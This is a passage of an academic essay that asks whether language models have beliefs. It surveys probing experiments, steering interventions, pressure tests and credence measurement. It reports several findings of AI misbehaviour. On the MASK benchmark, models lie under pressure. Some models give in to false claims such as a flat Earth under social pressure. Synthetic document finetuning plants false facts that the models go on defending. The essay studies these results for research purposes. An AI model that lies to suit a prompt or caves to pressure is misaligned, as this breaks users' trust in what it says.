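The figure of 0.88 is the probe's estimate of the label, based on the input it receives, and should not be read as the model's credence that Canberra is in Australia. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that training penalises the probe, not the model, for giving a bad probability.

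*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and correctly sorted 94 per cent of a test set of unambiguous truths and falsehoods. A sceptic might wonder whether the probe learned to make this distinction entirely from its labelled examples, rather than detecting one that the model already makes.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights and training four kinds of probe on its activations for sentences about animals. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true sentence above a random false one (AUROC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, and all four scored 1.0 with the trained weights. So the probes were reading something the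 model had acquired in training.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be there in a form that the probe can't detect. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that a linear probe correctly predicted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions 31.85 per cent of the time, while an attention probe, which can draw on many tokens at once, did so 87.98 per cent of the time. When the experimenters trained the same attention probe on random labels, it did no better than chance, which suggests that the first probe had not learned to answer the questions itself.

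### The negation test

Anyone who believes that the earth orbits the sun should reject the sentence "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Levinstein and Herrmann used this requirement to test whether probes had found anything like belief. They reimplemented Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's method on LLaMA 30b, now a very old model, and trained probes on plain statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements. The probes did well on plain statements about topics that were not in their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negations, about half of which were true. Finally, they trained new probes, adding to the training data the plain versions of the test sentences and some negations from a topic other than the one being tested.

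The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

| Topic | Layer (of 60) | Plain statements | Negations | Negations, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Scientific facts | 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Scientific facts | 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 60 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Companies | 56 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Companies | 52 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

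Five of the six original probes did worse than a coin toss on negations. The example with two numbers suggests how this could happen. Suppose that the sum of the activations really measures how closely a city is associated with a country, and that the word "not" doesn't change the sum. "Paris is not in France" would still score about 6, so the probe would wrongly call it true. "Paris is not in Japan" would score about 2, so the probe would wrongly call it false.

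Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a sentence and its negation. If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, its loss on the pair is

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first part penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Together they were meant to make the probe track truth, but a probe that gives 0.97 to every plain sentence and 0.03 to every negation has a loss of only 0.0009 and is right about half the time. The probe on LLaMA's last layer came close to this, with averages of 0.968 and 0.035, because it had learned to detect the word "not". Across different training runs, accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 per cent.

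Bao and colleagues thought the failures were due more to the model than to the probes. They trained probes on plain statements from six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B. The trend is encouraging, but a probe counted as successful if it scored above 0.5, so success on all six topics does not mean that the probes sorted negations well.

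The choice of layer matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 it misclassified almost all of their negations, while in the middle layers it handled negations well. A plausible explanation is that the model first represents something like the match between city and country, and only later combines it with "not". This does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, which came from the last layers of their model. Bao and colleagues' explanation fits those results better.

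Probes that pass the negation test may still be detecting some property other than truth. The labelled sentences have to be uncontroversial, so nearly every true one is also widely believed, easy to check online and found in textbooks. A probe that detected any of these properties would score just as well. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a useful test sentence because it is false but many people believe it. Researchers could collect more such sentences, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that anyone could rule out every rival property this way, since researchers can only use sentences they are sure are true or false.

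### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these failures by proposing four conditions for a representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why a model does its job well. The Llama model with random weights fails this condition, since nothing in its activations separated true sentences from false ones.

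Coherence covers both logic and wording. A state that marks a sentence as true should mark its negation as false, and it should mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same way as "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work for combined sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The state that caused the early probes' errors on negations is far from coherent.

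A state is uniform if the same way of reading it works across subjects. If one direction separated true from false sentences about cities and an unrelated direction did so for sentences about plants, a probe trained on cities would be useless for plants. Poulis and colleagues found a less extreme failure of uniformity. Probes found a truth direction for simple facts in earlier layers than for arithmetic or for claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Probes trained on one task also worked less well on others when checking a statement took several steps. Asking the model to judge whether each statement was correct changed the direction that the probes found.

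To explain the use condition, Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a stock forecaster who predicts accurately by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong about the market. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own bad predictions. A probe could likewise extract the truth from a model that makes no use of it. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that information about truth is easy to read in the early and middle layers, and that it later disappears or takes a form that a linear probe can't read. If a model marks "Canberra" as correct in layer 12 but the mark has no effect on anything the model goes on to write, the mark is not a belief under the use condition.

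Accuracy is an odd requirement for belief, because believers can be badly misinformed. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that someone could trick a model into very inaccurate beliefs by controlling its training data, and that a philosopher might prefer to require only that beliefs be reasonable given the evidence. They choose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, explain success. Their uniformity requirement is also partly practical. They accept that a model that tracked the truth in a piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single belief-like representation. A model that fails one of these conditions may therefore still have beliefs, so the conditions are more useful as a guide to finding beliefs than as a definition of belief.

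### Changing the activations

A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry some information. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers change the activations. In the example with two numbers, subtracting (2, 2) from the activations for "Paris is in France" turns (4, 2) into (2, 0), which is what "Paris is in Japan" produced. A researcher can make this change partway through the computation and let the later layers continue from the altered numbers. If the model was using the direction (2, 2) to keep track of truth, it should now treat the sentence as false. If nothing changes, the model probably wasn't using the information.

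The method works well for grammar. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers erased a model's information about whether a noun was singular or plural, and the model became worse at choosing the matching verb. The experimenters knew what to look for because a plural subject needs a plural verb. Beliefs are harder to test because their effects depend on goals. For example, if an honest adviser and a liar both believe that a bridge is unsafe, they will tell travellers opposite things.

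Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark avoided part of this difficulty by asking a model directly whether a statement was true or false. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark altered the supposed truth direction and compared the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" before and after. A systematic change is evidence that the model uses the direction, but the direction might represent only the answer "True" rather than truth. A broader experiment would shift the model's representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and then ask the model what to take on a rainy walk. If the model stopped suggesting an umbrella, the altered state would function more like a belief.

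*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a study of how models handle geometric constraints in design sketches, distinguishes four questions: whether a probe can read some information from a model, whether the model's own output reflects that information, whether changing the activations has any effect, and whether the effect is predictable enough to steer the model. Predictable steering is the best evidence that researchers have understood what a state does, because an experiment that disrupts a model's answers might only have damaged the model.

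In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. They trained controlled linear probes on activations from the residual stream (the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to) and from single attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another). Large models did well on accuracy. Steering the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which supports use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single heads.

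This is the best evidence so far that a language model can have states that meet all four conditions together. It is compatible with Poulis and colleagues' more pessimistic findings about uniformity. A probe trained only on cities may find a direction that works only for simple facts, while a probe trained on many subjects has to find one that works for all of them. How well such a direction works on a subject unlike any in its training still needs to be tested. The moderate score for coherence is a more serious weakness, though people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either.

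Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays in the system. The results will persuade someone who thinks this role is simple, but not someone who thinks it includes, say, conscious surprise when the belief turns out to be false.

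### What Othello-GPT represents

The clearest example of an internal representation in a language model comes from Othello-GPT, which learned only from transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's pieces, and the trapped pieces change colour. According to the newsletter AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans, Kenneth Li and colleagues used a game simulator to produce the transcripts. The transcripts recorded where each player moved but not which pieces changed colour, so the model never saw the board.

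Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes made many mistakes, but more complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). It was still unclear whether the model represented the board, because a complex probe might compute the board from a record of the moves. Linear probes succeeded once Neel Nanda and colleagues labelled each piece by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than by colour. A linear probe does little more than add up numbers, so it is unlikely to have computed the board from the moves.

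Researchers also intervened on the model's activations, altering them as if a piece had changed colour, and the model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board. So the model was using what those activations encoded as information about the board. Memorised openings would not explain this, since the altered position might never have come up in the game so far.

It is debatable whether Othello-GPT believes that there is a black piece on a certain square. Its representation of the board is less unified than the probe results suggest. Millière and Buckner cite later work according to which the model relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together usually give the right result. They also say there is no evidence that the model uses its representation of the board to try out future moves in search of a win. Othello-GPT uses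 this representation only to produce a legal move, whereas a person who believes that a corner is free can use that belief to plan an attack, warn a friend or explain a defeat.

Othello-GPT also has no obvious way to believe one thing about the board while supposing another. A player studying a position from an old game book represents the pieces without believing that they are on the table. Othello-GPT processes every sequence of moves in the same way, whether or not anyone has played it. The experiments give no more reason to call its states beliefs than to call them suppositions.

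### From representation to belief

Capable language models can distinguish what a character believes from what is true in a text. If a text says that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, they can correctly answer questions about both her belief and the cup. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* reports interventions on three models that suggest how they do this. The models seem to store the colour in the same kind of internal slot in both cases and use a separate mechanism to select whether to read Anna's version or the real one. When the experimenters swapped the contents of the slot between the two cases, the answer moved 87 to 95 per cent of the way to the other colour.

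If this is right, finding "blue" in the slot with a probe doesn't show whether the model takes the cup to be blue or is tracking Anna's mistake. Researchers would also have to examine the mechanism that reads the slot. The same may be true when the assistant plays a schoolteacher and has to keep what the character thinks about Australia separate from what the assistant itself would tell a traveller.

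Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a related problem about mere acceptance. Following Michael Bratman, they use "acceptance" more narrowly than Shah and Velleman do, to mean treating something as settled for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. For example, a hiker might pack for rain despite a good forecast. Such an assumption guides action, has to be reasonably consistent with the hiker's other plans, can concern any subject, and may be accurate. So a state could meet all four conditions and be an acceptance rather than a belief.

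But an acceptance can change with the stakes alone, whereas a belief should change only with the evidence. Suppose a coding agent has a state that marks "the dates in this file put the month first" as true. Researchers could raise the stakes of misreading the dates without giving the agent new evidence, and see whether the state changes. They could then show it a date such as 25/12, which can't put the month first. If the state changed only after the agent saw that date, it would look more like a belief. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse to make this distinction and that designing suitable data would itself be a research project. But they also think researchers need to study behaviour in many settings alongside activations, and an experiment of this kind would do both.

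In the Conference on Philosophy of AI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025), Andre Curtis-Trudel and Preston Lennon make a more general criticism. They criticize the view that having a belief or desire consists in having an internal representation with the right content, and that language models have such representations, or at least robust precursors of them. They argue that neither probes nor interventions have uncovered such representations in state-of-the-art models. Goldstein and Levinstein, by contrast, think the evidence for internal representations is strong.

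Part of the disagreement may be about what kind of representation is at issue. Othello-GPT represents a board, and a truth direction separates true sentences from false ones, but neither is obviously a state with the content that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A truth direction could simply mark a content as true. To have a belief, the model would also need to represent the content itself, and most probing experiments don't test for this because they supply the content in a complete sentence. If a model plans a trip to the Australian parliament and nobody has mentioned capitals, a probe has no sentence about the capital to classify. It would be better evidence of belief to find a state in the model with the content that Canberra is the capital, and to show that this state guided the plan.

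Mendozza and Søgaard later found that steering reliably changed their models' behaviour, which weakens the criticism about use but does not remove the worry about content. Curtis-Trudel and Lennon say only that it might be premature to accept that models have beliefs in this sense, and they offer their argument as a guide to further experiments. Their argument therefore does not support the claim in premise 1 that models cannot have beliefs.

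### When an internal state is wrong

If belief is essentially subject to a norm, a state might meet all four conditions and still not be a belief. Papineau imagines "schmelievers", whose states track the truth without being subject to a norm, and those states could also meet the conditions. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about representation, that a state can carry information and affect behaviour without being correct or incorrect. On their view, whether a state can be correct or incorrect depends on its function, which training may provide.

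Once a theory specifies a function, researchers can test experimentally whether a particular error is a failure to perform it. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers first check whether the model has internally misclassified the subject as plural. If so, they change that internal state to singular and leave everything else alone. If the model then writes the correct verb, the misclassification probably caused the error.

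The same method could be applied to a model that says "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. The model may have a state that represents Sydney as the capital, in which case correcting that state would correct the answer. Or the state may already be correct, and the model says "Sydney" because it is playing the schoolteacher. The answer would be false in both cases, but only in the first would the model have a false internal state that could violate a norm of belief.

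If post-training gives such states the function of being accurate, a mere constitutivist could accept a result of the first kind as strong evidence against the structural premise. A normativist would want evidence of an obligation, which nobody could find by measuring activations or neurons. So a normativist who thinks that infants have beliefs cannot treat this as a problem only for language models.

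## Experiments on how stable models' apparent beliefs are

Suppose a model says on Monday that the capital of Australia is Canberra and on Tuesday, when asked a slightly different question, that it is Sydney. Even if a probe found a truth direction in its activations on both days, most people would hesitate to say that the model believed either thing. Beliefs normally stay the same when a question is reworded, fit with other beliefs, change with the evidence and guide action. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* include much the same requirements, and researchers have tested models on all of them.

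*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests how models handle users' beliefs, which leaves open whether models have any of their own. In one example, a user says they believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then asks whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true, but GPT-4o replied that it couldn't tell. The journal version tested 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer ones were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one.

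### Pressure to give up a belief

Rewording a question is the mildest test of how stable a model's apparent beliefs are. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites work by Moore and colleagues in which models answered simple factual questions fairly consistently when the wording, language or format changed, though they were less consistent on controversial topics.

A well-founded belief should also survive bad arguments. Sokol and colleagues tested this on candidates for what they call core beliefs, which a person couldn't give up without rethinking many others. If you hear that a friend has moved house, you just change your mind about where the friend lives. But accepting that the Earth is flat would mean rethinking astronomy, time zones and long-distance flights, so you will probably reject the claim even if you can't answer every argument for it.

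The experimenters presented each model with five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. When a model rejected a claim, they pressed the model to change its answer without offering any evidence about the claim. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model was only repeating its training data, exploited its earlier concessions and criticised its way of arguing. A model counted as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgement, but not if it merely admitted that it wasn't certain.

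Appeals to friendship were enough to make all eight models in the first round, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, give in, typically within three to eight turns. In February 2026, some of their successors, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these earlier methods but eventually gave in to a sceptical argument. They conceded that they could not independently check their training data, then that this affected their confidence in particular claims, and finally they stopped defending the original claim. With the most resistant models, the experimenters also had to point out the models' debating tactics.

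Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five true propositions did not function as core beliefs under these conditions. Their test was strict, because they ran five conversations for each model and claim and counted a failure if the model gave in during any of them. They did not compare these propositions with less important ones, so a model might still be much less likely to give up "2 + 2 = 4" than a minor fact about Spain. They also did not test people. A person who suspends judgement about arithmetic after reading Descartes will still use it to count their change, so giving in during a conversation may not show that a proposition isn't a core belief.

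It is also unclear whether the models changed their beliefs or just followed instructions. One prompt demanded that the model state the false claim plainly and without caveats. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described horizons as boundaries and a sun that circles overhead like a lamp, but a novelist might write the same thing without believing it. A practical request could help settle the question, as it could for the assistant playing a schoolteacher. If the model still recommended flying from Sydney to Santiago across the far south of the Pacific, which is the shortest route only on a globe, it would be relying on a round Earth.

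### Asking again without the pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared what models say under pressure with what they say when asked neutrally. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the poverty rate in the United States in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, such as having to write a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no questions the experimenters add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, the experimenters count them as the model's belief and count a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie.

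By this measure, Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. All three models are now old. Among the models tested, those trained with more computing power were more accurate in their neutral answers and passed the consistency checks more often, but they were not more honest.

The benchmark can't establish that models have beliefs, since it defines a belief as a consistent answer in the absence of pressure. A sceptic can say that a prompt set in a press office and a quiz question call for different text, and that the model supplies both. There is still a reason to treat the neutral answer as special, which is that it comes back when the question changes, whereas the false statement tends to disappear when the model no longer has a reason to make it. The experimenters also asked GPT-4o, in a way meant to take it out of its role,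 whether it had lied in its answers to the pressure prompts. Its replies matched their own classification in 83.6 per cent of cases. So when a model in the earlier experiment agreed that the Earth was flat, this may not have changed what it would say in a neutral setting.

A model's answers can also stay consistent while the apparent belief behind them changes. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model secretly picks an item from a list and answers yes-or-no questions about it, and tracks which item the model favours after each turn. A model that started with a penguin and drifted to an ostrich could correctly say throughout that its animal was a flightless bird. This is more of a worry for a choice made during a conversation than for a fact like Australia's capital, which is stored in the model's fixed weights.

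### Training models on false facts

Pressure tests start from what a model already accepts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead tried to give a model new beliefs to compare with what it had learned in the ordinary way. One false claim they used was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

They tried three methods on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The first was an instruction in the prompt, written to be as convincing as possible. The second edited the parts of the network associated with a particular fact. The third was synthetic document finetuning. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which the false fact was true, and had a language model generate many varied documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. They then trained Llama to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000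 ordinary web pages.

To measure how deep a belief went, they first checked whether the model used it when the prompt didn't mention it. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, list safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Next they challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asking it to find the error in a passage that assumed the false fact, and having another model argue against it for four turns. Finally, they used probes to see whether the model represented the false fact the same way it represented true ones.

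Editing the network worked poorly throughout. Prompting and document training both led the model to apply the false facts in related tasks, but prompted models often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on documents mostly kept them, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent that they were true. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one transcript, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

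Research on internal states raised the problem that a state which guides action may be a supposition rather than a belief. The states of the prompted and trained models differ roughly as supposing and believing do. The prompted model acts like someone who has agreed to assume something. It uses the claim in its work but drops it when asked what it really thinks. The trained model treats the claim as settled. A standard truth probe did not detect this difference, because it classified most of the false facts as true whether the model was prompted or trained.

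A stricter test did find traces of the training. Slocum and colleagues trained a smaller model on 20 false and 20 true claims, then trained probes specifically to tell the true from the false. The probes caught most of the false claims. Among those the model had learned from documents, they missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. The experimenters point out that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief. The artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe may have picked up on that.

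These results pose a difficulty for Hofweber and colleagues' view that a state must have truth as its standard to be a belief. The training rewarded the model for predicting documents that the experimenters had deliberately made false, so it did not select the new state for being true. Yet the new state behaved much like the model's other states. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that earlier post-training had already made truth the standard for the whole system to which the new state was added. Similarly, a child whose parents lie about where babies come from still has a belief about this, even though nobody chose the story for its accuracy.

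### Credence from the probability of "yes"

The discussion so far has treated belief as all or nothing, but people are surer of some things than of others. Hofweber and colleagues propose calculating a model's credence, or how strongly it believes something, from its next-token probabilities. They call this the Minimal Assent Connection. The model is asked "Is it the case that p?", and the more strongly it believes p, the higher the probability it should assign to "yes" as the next word.

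Two corrections are needed. A model can agree by saying "sure" or "indeed", so the calculation adds up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, as(p), and of dissenting, ds(p). The model may also dodge the question, for instance by saying that an AI can't comment. Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out and take the share of assent in what remains:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

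The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Question | Assent | Dissent | Other replies | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the case that Canberra is the capital of Australia? | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9 |
| Is it the case that Canberra is not the capital of Australia? | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.3 |

The two credences add up to 1.2, although exactly one of the propositions is true. If the model bought a ticket on each at a price equal to its credence, it would pay $1.20 for a pair that always returns $1. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

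Hofweber and colleagues do not treat a total of 1.2 as a sign that they have defined credence wrongly. They think that credences in a proposition and its negation ought to add up to 1, but that someone can have credences that don't. Their argument for the "ought" uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. If Canberra is the capital, the model scores

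(1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.10,

and if it isn't, the model scores 1.30. Credences of 0.8 and 0.2 would score 0.08 and 1.28, so they are closer to the truth either way. The mathematical result behind this, due to James Joyce, is that any credences that break the laws of probability can be improved in the same way, whatever the facts turn out to be. A model that aims at truth therefore has a reason to be coherent. A base model has no such reason on their view, and enough contradictory training text could push both of its credences above 0.5.

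The 1.2 could also arise because the model tends to say "yes" to any question. The calculation would then reflect that tendency as well as the model's degree of confidence. It also measures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, and they accept that it would fail for a model that could lie. If the MASK results show lying, that limit already matters, although a model has less reason to lie when the question is neutral.

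### Objections to measuring credence

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine three common ways to measure a model's confidence: asking the model how confident it is, asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, and reading off the probability of a word such as "True". The Minimal Assent Connection is a version of one of these methods. Keeling and Street think it is plausible that models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. But they argue that these methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them.

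Asking a model for a number is the least reliable way to measure its confidence, because chance partly determines each word of the reply. A model that gives 75 per cent as its confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* might give 90 on another run.

Repeating the question deals with the chance element. If the model names Fincher in 95 trials out of 100, researchers can put its credence at about 0.95. But the count also depends on the temperature, a setting T that makes the output more or less predictable. The network gives each possible token k a score xₖ, and the system converts the scores into probabilities:

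pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T).

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.75 and "Sydney" 0.25. At a temperature of 0.5 the same scores yield 0.90 and 0.10, and at 2 they yield about 0.63 and 0.37. The user can change the temperature without changing anything the model has learned, so these can't all be its credence. The sampling method matters too, since some methods exclude less likely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and excluding no tokens. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reflect the model's confidence.

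The third method avoids random draws, but it assigns probabilities to tokens rather than to propositions, as credences do. The Minimal Assent Connection links the two by definition, which leaves open whether the resulting number functions as a credence. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that it does, since a model could correctly answer a multiple-choice question about how some information affects an outcome, yet fail to use the same information in its next-token probabilities.

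If the number is a credence, it should change in the right way when the model gets new evidence, and it should help explain what the model does. Researchers can test both predictions.

### Changing credences in response to evidence

Bayes' theorem says how much a piece of evidence should change a credence. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.2 that a patient has diabetes. A blood test then comes back high, which happens with 60 per cent of diabetic patients and 15 per cent of others. The new credence should be

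(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.5.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, gave seven models part of a patient's record, measured the probability each assigned to diabetes, then revealed the rest and measured it again. They also asked each model how likely the new information was with and without diabetes, and used its answers to work out what its second probability should have been. The second probability was typically off by about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first.

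An Apple study, *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026), suggests that departing from Bayes' theorem can sometimes help a model. The study treats a model as a rule that turns old probabilities and some evidence into new probabilities, and measures how far the result is from the Bayesian one, a distance called the information processing gap. Some ways of having a model take in evidence produced nearly Bayesian changes, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better performance. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world. For example, if a model wrongly estimated that high blood sugar was as common in healthy people as in people with diabetes, following Bayes' theorem would mean ignoring the blood test, and a crude habit of associating high sugar with diabetes would work better. But if that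 habit guides the model's answers, the estimates it gives when asked may not be its beliefs about blood sugar.

The diabetes experiment required a one-letter answer, so models couldn't write out their reasoning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' theorem without written reasoning, but do far better when they can reason in writing and run code. Part of their test used a fictional world of protein types and laboratory experiments, newly invented each time so that a model couldn't have read about it. With both written reasoning and code, models came close to the correct probabilities even where no exact formula for them exists.

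This is a large gain in skill, but being able to calculate how evidence should change a belief is different from tending to change one's own beliefs that way. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models searching for good experiments overreacted to new data and largely overwrote what they had started with. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in games, the beliefs researchers read from a model's internal states changed in a more Bayesian way than the beliefs it stated, at least in the early rounds, but the quality of the changes declined as play went on.

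### Acting on a credence

Someone who thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance should bet that it will happen if the market's odds imply 50 per cent. Pal and colleagues asked the same seven models for the probabilities of future events and then had them bet on them at the market's odds. No model's bets matched its own probabilities more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet the wrong way more often than not. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so ignorance of how to bet doesn't explain the mismatch.

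When the experimenters changed the goal from maximising money to a more cautious one, each model still mostly bet in the same direction, so something fairly stable was guiding its bets. It wasn't the forecast the model had given earlier. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the models saw the market's odds only when it was time to bet, and a sensible forecaster may reconsider after learning that the market disagrees.

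Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong, and checked whether they defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that higher confidence always went with more resistance, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 when confidence was measured from token probabilities, but 0.59 when it was measured by repeated sampling. Llama's behaviour therefore looks random or moderately sensible depending on how researchers measure credence, as we would expect from Keeling and Street's work.

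In a post on what he calls "LLM psychology", Wilder describes a test that compares credences with actions more directly. An agent's beliefs should summarize all the information it has. Suppose a model states a probability that a patient has heart disease and then recommends a treatment. If the patient's true condition helps predict the recommendation even after we account for the stated probability, the model must have used information that the probability leaves out. Wilder reports that strong models come close to passing this test on simple decisions of this kind, and he therefore thinks it is useful to describe them as having beliefs in such cases.

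### How much inconsistency belief allows

People fail many of these tests too. In *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), Bayes' theorem was the best single model of people's choices in a simple classification task, but many people gave new evidence too much or too little weight. ChatGPT did worse than people in version 3.5 but performed nearly perfectly in version 4o. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the errors in four models' probability judgements mirrored human ones. If such errors ruled out belief, they would rule it out for people as well.

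There must still be some limit to how disordered an agent with beliefs can be. Wilder imagines an agent whose response to one situation doesn't let you infer anything about its response to any other, and says that such an agent has no beliefs. A perfect Bayesian, whose every choice follows from its probabilities and goals, is at the other extreme. People and models are somewhere in between. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision-maker can truthfully report beliefs that break the laws of probability and act on them, so beliefs don't have to be perfectly coherent even to guide action.

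Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational, which means violating norms of rationality that apply to you, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, from being arational, which means that those norms don't apply to you, as they don't to a toaster. A model's contradictions don't show whether it is irrational or arational, because they might be failures to be coherent or might accurately reflect contradictory training text. To separate these two causes, researchers would have to train models on text whose consistency they controlled.

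A failed test also does not always show that a model lacks a capacity. Millière and Buckner apply psychologists' distinction between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A model that must answer with a single letter may fail at a task it can do when it has room to reason. The failures in these experiments vary with the model, the prompt and the amount of reasoning, and several became less severe within months. To defend premise 1, that models cannot have beliefs, one would need to identify a kind of instability that every language model must have because of how it is built, and none of these experiments does so.

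The evidence for stable belief can be much weaker for a particular model and proposition. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, one of Slocum and colleagues' models used the cube law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Similarly, a person may tell a colleague that the bank is closed on Saturdays and then set off on a Saturday to pay in a cheque. We would say they forgot for a moment, and expect them to stop when they remember. The model may have nothing that corresponds to remembering, because each kind of request produces a different answer and neither answer corrects the other. Saying either that the model believes the cube law or that it doesn't would mislead anyone who wanted to predict what it will do next.

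## Whether knowledge requires belief

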